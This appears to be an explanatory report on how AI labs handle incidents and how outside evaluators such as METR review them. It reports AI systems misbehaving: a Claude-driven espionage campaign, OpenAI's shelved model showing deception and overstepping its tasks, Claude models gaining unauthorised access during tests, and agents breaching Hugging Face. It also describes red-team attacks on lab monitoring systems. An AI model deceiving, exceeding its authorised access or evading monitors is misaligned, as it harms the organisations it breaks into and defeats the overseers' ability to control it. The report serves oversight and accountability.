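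If xAI's rules allowed the images, the policy was at fault, and more reviewers would have enforced the same permissive rules. If the rules forbade the images but the filter was too weak or nobody acted on complaints, xAI lacked the capacity to enforce them. The staffing reports make a lack of capacity plausible, but they don't show that it caused the images. A very small team can also fail in both ways at once, because the same people have to write the rules before a launch, test the filter, and handle complaints afterwards. At that size, a few more people with the authority to change or delay a product would probably help more than extra chips.

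## Why does incident response still depend on people?

Incident response depends on people because someone has to decide what to shut down, whom to warn and when a repair is good enough to use. Models can speed up much of the work around those decisions, such as searching logs and writing patches, which often leaves more decisions waiting for people. In 2026, for example, Anthropic's models found software flaws much faster than people could check or fix them.

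Incident response has seven stages. Responders detect a problem, triage it (decide how urgent it is), investigate what happened, contain the damage, repair the cause, notify those affected, and draw lessons. The problem may be misuse by a customer, a software flaw, or a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

### A ten-day investigation

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the attackers stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Over ten days, Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. The company published its account, *Disrupting the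 first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, in mid-November 2025.

Software can flag unusual activity, but triage requires context. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security company and were testing defences, as real security companies do. To tell an attack from a legitimate test, a responder may need to know who the customer is and whether the target agreed to the test.

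Models helped most with the investigation, where Anthropic's team used Claude extensively to analyse the data. If that analysis had taken eight of the ten days, making it ten times faster would have cut the investigation to 2.8 days, most of them spent on decisions and phone calls.

Closing an account takes seconds, but someone has to judge when to do it. An early ban may prompt the attackers to switch to accounts that investigators haven't found yet, but waiting leaves the victims exposed. Notifying victims depends on having contacts, because a warning helps only if it reaches someone at the target who believes it and can act on it.

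### More flaws than anyone can fix

The best figures on the later stages come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws it finds to the maintainers of open-source projects, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, and keeps a public ledger of these findings.

The security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November. Of its 7,349 entries, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, and 193 were still waiting to be reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The rest were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn.

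The figure of 217 is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws on its dashboard out of 5,087 disclosed, or 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two sets of figures, explains that the 629 include every flaw maintainers have released a fix for, even if they never answered the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its review by advertising its own products.

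Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog is growing quickly. In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the totals at that time, which allows a comparison:

| | May 22 | November 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +3,491 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +532 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +2,959 |

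Maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every flaw they patched. At the rate they were patching, the 4,458 remaining flaws would take almost four years to clear, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

Most findings haven't even reached a maintainer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by November 2, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Since late summer, the number of candidates had grown by 11,813 and the number reviewed by only 1,368. More compute would increase the number of candidates but not the number reviewed. Anthropic said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

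Anthropic responded partly by passing the checking on to maintainers. It launched a scanner that lets them request a scan and triage the results themselves, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 34 of these were public by early November. Curl had rejected 19 of the 34 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and not yet assessed the other nine. If each report takes two hours to assess, all 45 would take more than two working weeks.

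Maintainers also have to correct severity ratings, because ratings that mark almost everything as urgent don't help anyone choose what to fix first. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Outside firms reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them. KIberblick notes that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, so a finding can be valid by Anthropic's definition and still be of no use to the person who receives it. That may be why the figure seems hard to reconcile with curl's experience.

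### Can AI write the patches too?

A lab could remove a real part of the work by sending a tested patch with every report. Models can write patches, and a computer can check that the original attack no longer works and that the project's existing tests still pass. VentureBeat reported that when Anthropic validated its first 500 or so findings, it brought in outside professionals to confirm flaws and write patches.

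A patch still has to reach users. The security firm SRLabs lists four steps after a flaw is found: maintainers accept the report, someone merges the fix, the project releases a new version, and everyone who depends on the project adopts it. A model can't complete any of these steps on its own authority. Passing tests also don't prove that a patch is safe to merge, because it may break behaviour that users rely on but nobody tested. The maintainers then have to deal with the complaints, and many important projects are maintained by a few volunteers.

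*Claude Security* describes the same division of labour in Anthropic's own product, which proposes changes for people to review and doesn't apply them itself. A company can relax that rule for its own code, as the Claude Code team has done for low-risk changes, but not for somebody else's project.

This probably explains part of why far more issues have been fixed in Anthropic's own systems than in other people's projects. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports on repairs to the company's own systems, where Anthropic has the authority to make changes and the staff who know the code. The total in the title is almost 29 times the 629 patches in other people's projects. The comparison is rough, since an internal "issue" may be a wrong setting that takes a minute to correct.

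Checking findings carefully before reporting them also seems to help. KIberblick, which runs a much smaller search for flaws, verifies every finding and attaches evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. It reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and 80% now have fixes. Fifteen projects can get far more personal attention than 680, so Anthropic would need many more reviewers to copy the method.

Paid staff don't guarantee quick fixes either. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers at Alt Security found flaws in software built on a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Some of the affected software came from Amazon Web Services. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws the researchers had named publicly, but many of the dozens reported privately still had none.

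### The PHP emergency

Reporting a software flaw privately works only while the flaw stays secret. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Normally, developers prepare a fix in secret and publish it before attackers learn about the flaw. This time, news of the flaw leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit it before it was repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

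To contain the threat, each of those organisations had to choose between causing its own outage and risking a break-in. A model could list the servers running PHP and install the update on a test copy within minutes. But someone with the authority to restrict a site used by millions of people had to be reachable when the news broke. Without such a person, an organisation could have left its servers exposed even with the patch available.

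By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The quick response may have prevented more serious attacks, or attackers may have been slower than people feared. Either way, someone else's leak set the deadline by which the PHP developers had to finish their work.

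More maintainers will soon work to short deadlines, because Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. That could make some projects act faster, but it doesn't give them more reviewers.

### Stopping a model before release

When the problem is the model itself, a lab can contain it most easily by not releasing it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the launch after the model failed the company's safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

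OpenAI made the decision itself, using its own evidence and standard. Compute could produce the test results, but people had set the standard in advance and then had to keep to it when that meant giving up a launch. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was short.

The same decision would have been much harder a month after release, when customers would have built products on the model. To withdraw a model quickly, a lab therefore needs an older version ready to take over and someone already authorized to make the change.

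### Reporting deadlines

Laws now limit how long a lab can take to report an incident to a government. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
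| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

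The first report is fairly short. In California, it includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. The EU code also requires an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

A model can draft the required report from the incident log. Deciding whether an event qualifies is harder, because it takes someone who understands both the technical facts and the legal definition, and who can commit the company to an answer. In an investigation like Anthropic's in 2025, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on the third day, with a week of work left. The people who understood the incident best would have had to stop investigating it to brief lawyers.

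The shortest deadlines also require staff at night and on weekends. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40-hour weeks, even without allowing for holidays and illness. Doing the same for an engineer, an investigator and a lawyer takes at least 13 people, although most can be on call at home.

### Why responders need spare time

Incidents don't arrive at a steady rate, so a team with just enough staff for an average week will fall behind in a bad one. Queueing theory gives a rough idea of the cost. In the standard model for one responder, with cases arriving at random and taking varying amounts of time:

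average wait = handling time × u / (1 − u)

Here *u* is the share of the responder's time that cases take up. If a case takes one day on average, the waits are:

| Share of time busy | Average wait before work starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 days |

If responders are idle half the time, raising their workload to 90% makes each new incident wait nine times as long, so a team with that much idle time may not be too large. Real incidents cluster more than those in the model. A single leak like PHP's creates work for thousands of organisations on the same day, so it is hard to borrow help from outside.

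Compute can create some of this spare time. If models halve the time a responder spends on each case, a responder who was busy 90% of the time is now busy 45% of the time, and the average wait falls from nine days to about ten hours. But if the lab then assigns twice as many cases, the wait rises to four and a half days. How much faster AI makes response therefore depends on how much of the saved time managers leave unused.

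David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, argued in The Atlantic in October 2026 that the company leaves too little room for care. He had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote that his colleagues were smart and hardworking, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

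OpenAI usually releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson says this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as models become more capable. One of his examples is that OpenAI's own agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wants labs to learn from nuclear power plants, which use "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026) so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

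His argument is strongest for failures that nobody can undo. Trial and error is a reasonable way to improve a filter that sometimes refuses harmless questions, but a poor way to learn how to contain agents that break into other companies' systems. Redundant checks also need to fail independently. If two reviewers each miss 10% of problems independently, together they will miss only 1%, but if both are rushing to meet the same launch deadline, they are likely to miss many of the same problems.

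OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. These measures could prevent some incidents and catch others sooner, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same week, which is evidence that it will give up a launch date. But in Constantin's account of the reply, OpenAI doesn't mention spare staff or more time between launches, which Robinson says the company lacks.

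OpenAI's spare capacity has become harder to judge. In August, the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. If those groups gained people along with the duties, OpenAI may respond as well as before. If they were already busy, the queueing formula suggests that even modest extra work could delay the next response by days.

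## What can outsiders check without the lab's cooperation?

Without a lab's cooperation, outsiders can test how its released models respond to prompts. If the lab has published a model's weights, they can also study the model's internal computations. They can't test a model before its release, see how the lab's own agents behave or find out how the lab divides its compute. More staff and chips let outsiders run more tests of released models but don't give them access to the lab's records.

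| Access | What outsiders can learn | What more staff or compute adds | What it can't replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | How the model responds to users | More prompts, languages and repeated runs | Results for models the lab hasn't released |
| Unreleased model | Some abilities and risks before launch | More tests before the deadline | A later deadline |
| Weights | How the model computes its answers, and how further training changes it | Larger interpretability experiments | Evidence of how the lab uses the model |
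| Internal monitoring and records | Past incidents, weak safeguards, use of compute | Faster searches and more interviews | Records the lab withholds |

### Released models

Outsiders can do a lot of useful work with only public access. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers and outsiders report on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely by third parties.

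Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. Anyone can measure these by sending prompts and comparing the answers. Developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. But only developers could report authoritatively on their data sources, moderation work, costs and infrastructure. Interviews with developers suggested that such disclosures get low priority unless they help a product gain users or satisfy a legal requirement.

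The choice of sources probably makes outsiders' work look better than it is, because Reuel and colleagues included developers' blog posts and press releases but kept only peer-reviewed work from their search for third-party studies. This choice can't explain the gap on costs and working conditions, which outsiders can't learn about from a model's answers.

More staff can partly make up for missing records. Researchers could interview moderators who are willing to talk, or estimate a model's electricity use from the hardware it probably runs on. These estimates may be far off, and a lab that knows the real figure doesn't have to correct them.

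### Unreleased models

Before a release, the lab decides who can test the model and for how long. METR had ten business days of API access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). METR's time-horizon evaluation alone usually takes one to two weeks. METR ran only a few tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

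With more chips, METR could have rerun some of the 212 benchmarks. If a tenth of the scores were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one. But rerunning the reported tests can't reveal tests that the lab ran but didn't report, and extra chips don't give people more days to investigate a strange result. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

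### Weights, records and monitoring

Few outsiders have the weights of closed models, so most do their interpretability work on open-weight models. Even outsiders with the weights could miss failures that come from how a lab runs its model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake, which nobody could have found by studying the weights, had connected Claude to the real internet.

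Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that the search had missed and found the fourth incident there. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, first flagging 9.2 million for signs of internet access and then having Claude review those. The scan turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

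Reading 9.2 million transcripts at one minute each would take one person about 153,000 hours, or 85 working years, so compute can replace decades of labour once a team has the records. An outside group with the same chips but no transcripts couldn't have started. Anthropic had the chips and the transcripts, but still missed an incident because its first search didn't cover the right files.

Testing a lab's monitoring can take very few people. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a single METR employee attacked some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. In the other, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Checking a fix also requires access,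 so a visiting team can leave without knowing whether the lab fixed the weaknesses it found.

### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its wishes. It claims, among other things, that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed throughout a model's behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

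Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. An argument from limited abilities weakens as models become more capable, so Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards and training.

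The three reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight, and their only internal evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Even so, it changed one of their judgements. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. More reviewers with only the public version would not have had those examples.

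Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Still, a veto is a serious limit on outside review because readers may never learn that a vetoed review existed, whereas they can see that a published one has gaps.

### METR's November assessment

METR's next review examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR called the access "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), but it didn't include unrestricted use of internal systems or unreleased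 models, according to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark measure gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

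METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. A table in its report lists the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

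Outsiders could have got fairly close to the benchmark figure without METR's access. Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, which Anthropic had already published in a system card. That change is small compared with the uncertainty. But he notes that someone who saw only public models could argue that the release of Mythos was a single jump, with no lasting change in speed.

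METR's access mattered more for explaining the speed-up and forecasting what comes next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the redacted details behind that conclusion. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Hiring more experts would not help unless Anthropic let them see the evidence.

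The private material also showed a difference in emphasis between Anthropic's public and internal statements. The public version of its August report described a considerable speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate for 1.97, but the public version gave readers no indication of how close the estimate was to two.

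METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Public evidence can sometimes settle a question that a lab's own evidence leaves open. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated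 any key field. Such evidence comes too late to help decide whether to release a model.

### The case for keeping information private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Malicious actors could use some of the information, and some of it, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Privacy is another reason, because usage records may contain medical or business details that users never agreed to show an evaluator.

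The security concern is reasonable because each outside team that holds a copy of a lab's secrets gives thieves another target, and small organisations may be easier to break into. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in the first and probed METR's publicly accessible systems in the second. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reply that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A lab could let a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. It could also have AI summarise or analyse records it can't share directly. The auditors could then publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives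 and, in some cases, regulators.

Reading records on site guards well against theft, because the auditors take no copies away. AI summaries help with privacy, but someone has to check that they don't leave out the worst cases.

Neither arrangement resolves the concerns Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which gives her own views rather than those of METR, where she works. She argues that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. METR has to work out what counts as good evidence while reviewing it, without the agreed rules that financial auditors can apply. Cotra thinks the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements whose basis outsiders can't see.

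Anthropic's reason for the November redactions also has a safety argument behind it, because details that help other developers could speed up the whole field. The argument is most convincing for training methods and algorithmic progress. It would be much less convincing as a reason to stop METR from checking how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety, the part of the assessment that the company dropped. Anthropic had already published a 6% safety share for one week, so competitors would have learned very little from confirmation that the figure was correct.

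Mowshowitz wishes Anthropic had redacted less but accepts the redactions if the report couldn't have appeared without them. He also wants Congress to subpoena the company. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence without making it public, but they would still need experts to interpret it.

Companies do not always redact METR's work as heavily as Anthropic did. Early in 2026, METR studied the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. A study of training progress probably involves more trade secrets than a study of whether agents could escape control.

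### What an audit would cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
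| AAL-3 | Take fewer of the company's claims for granted and examine a wider range of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gather enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The estimated cost is $300,000 to $600,000 for the first level of audit, $1 million or more for the second, and several million dollars a year for the highest. These estimates are all very uncertain, and the last is the least reliable because nobody yet knows how to do an audit at that level.

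As a rough comparison, METR's November assessment took two and a half people 11 weeks. That is about 1,100 hours, which would cost $165,000 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in its August study. The figure excludes overheads and compute, and the assessment covered only one question about one company. METR saw far more non-public information than an ordinary AAL-1 audit would need, but it couldn't have ruled out deception, since it worked largely with data that Anthropic chose to show it.

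None of these prices is high for a frontier lab. Anthropic spends $5 million on compute in a little over an hour, at its rate for July to September 2026. Qualified auditors are probably scarcer than money, because they must understand frontier models and not depend on the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly, and propose accreditation and an "auditor of auditors" to keep standards from slipping.

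### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. The company said in October that it had started giving a METR team this access. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

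An embedded team can keep its findings up to date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models and safeguards change. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models 16 weeks later, in November. If time horizons double every four months, leading models could by then complete tasks almost twice as long.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that embedding METR at Anthropic would not provide real oversight, because METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic if it were held to the standards for accountants.

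Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR still depends on companies for access, and it notes that criticising redactions could affect whether they grant it access again.

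METR's published criticism is good evidence that it hasn't simply become an advocate for Anthropic. It called the company's risk report far from adequate and told readers how much evidence was missing. But METR can't delay a release or make Anthropic hand over a document. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors answer to a government and a bank can't send them away. With five evaluators instead of two and a half, METR could hold more interviews and check more data, but Anthropic could still end the arrangement.

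### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders sometimes learn about a lab from its employees without the company's permission. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story, said the three worked on safety and had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

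The dismissals may have protected safety or harmed it, depending on what the researchers shared. If they shared trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them, and no lab could give evaluators deep access without enforcing confidentiality. If they shared evidence of a danger the company was ignoring, the dismissals would discourage the people best placed to warn outsiders.

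A lab could reduce this conflict by letting staff take safety concerns, with the evidence, to an evaluator it has already cleared to see confidential material. Staff would then have an alternative to staying silent or breaking the rules. The evaluator would need the right to publish its conclusions, because otherwise the lab could still keep a serious warning from the public.

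## Can small organisations keep up as models grow?

"Keeping up" can mean testing each new model in time, producing findings that labs use, or checking labs' claims about their own safety. Small organisations do best at producing findings, because a few researchers with modest compute can still discover something that changes what labs study. They can test many released models within weeks, but only a few small organisations get to test models before release. They can check a lab's claims about its internal systems only if the lab gives them access.

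### Staff and budgets

Most groups outside the labs are tiny. The September 2025 tally of technical safety staff found 620 people at 68 organisations, an average of about nine each, even with the labs included.

| Organisation | Main work | Staff | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluations and reviews of labs | At least 32, of whom 25 are technical | November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations, especially for hidden goals | 19 | September 2025 |
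| Transluce | Interpretability | 15 | September 2025 |
| Redwood Research | AI control | 10 | September 2025 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testing and research | More than 100 technical | June 2026 |

METR has advertised research jobs at $250,000 to $450,000 a year. If its 25 technical staff all earned the midpoint, their salaries would total about $8.75 million a year. Anthropic's safety researchers would spend that much on compute in about two days, at the estimated rate of $400 million in three months.

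METR is funded by donations. It accepts no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. This access protects METR from rising prices as long as the companies keep providing it.

The UK AI Security Institute is the large exception, with £66 million a year and priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) compares its £360 million of government backing with the roughly $10 million that its US counterpart will receive this year. In October, the British government planned to invest another £120 million in the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

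At the exchange rate The New York Times used, £66 million is about $88 million. That is nearly nine times the US centre's budget and ten times the estimate for METR's technical salaries, but it would pay for only about three weeks of Anthropic's safety compute. An outside organisation therefore can't expect to match the scale of a lab's experiments, even with government backing, and has to choose questions it can answer with smaller ones.

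### What a fellowship buys

Fellowships give new researchers a few months of mentoring, a stipend and some compute. MATS, one of the largest, has offered a compute budget of $12,000 for a 12-week programme. Anthropic's fellowship has offered about $15,000 a month for compute.

At $3 per chip-hour, a $12,000 MATS budget pays for 4,000 chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip machine for about three weeks. This would cover the 3,000 chip-hours Epoch AI gave each model in its test of whether agents could invent a training technique. It would also cover the main training run for a natural language autoencoder on a 27-billion-parameter model, at about $1,700. Anthropic's $18,000 automated research run would exceed the budget.

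An Anthropic fellow gets about $45,000 of compute in three months, while the company's own safety staff probably have more than $1 million each. A fellow can therefore run many experiments on small models but can't repeat a lab's largest experiments. The fellowship's mentors may matter as much as its money, since they know which small experiments would interest the lab.

### Counting papers

Published counts of safety papers provide little information about small organisations. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, or about 2% of all AI research. It used a broad definition of safety, so the total includes much work that has nothing to do with frontier models.

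A 2025 count by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure and colleagues found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The count didn't include nonprofits or government institutes, so it can't show their share of the research.

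A count of papers would miss part of these organisations' work. METR publishes many of its assessments as web reports, and the British institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. Labs also leave much of their work unpublished. Joint papers are hard to attribute, because a single paper can have authors from a lab, a nonprofit and two universities.

Papers also differ greatly in value. In an older online debate about academic safety research, one researcher guessed that the small community dedicated to AI safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and thought that counting researchers gave academia too much credit. A better measure would have to track which findings other researchers and labs later used.

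### Five influential results

These five results from 2025 show what outsiders can do. They were chosen because they are well known, so they can't be used to estimate what share of important findings comes from small groups.

| Result | Authors' institutions | Models | Help from a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | METR | Frontier models from several companies | Model access |
| Emergent misalignment | Truthful AI, universities and others | GPT-4o and open-weight models | A fine-tuning service |
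| Subliminal learning | Anthropic's fellowship, Truthful AI, universities and others | Mainly GPT-4.1 nano, also a small open-weight model | Fellowship funding and an Anthropic coauthor |
| Training against covert behaviour | Apollo Research and OpenAI | OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI trained the models |
| Poisoning with a fixed number of documents | UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others | New models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters | Joint project with Anthropic |

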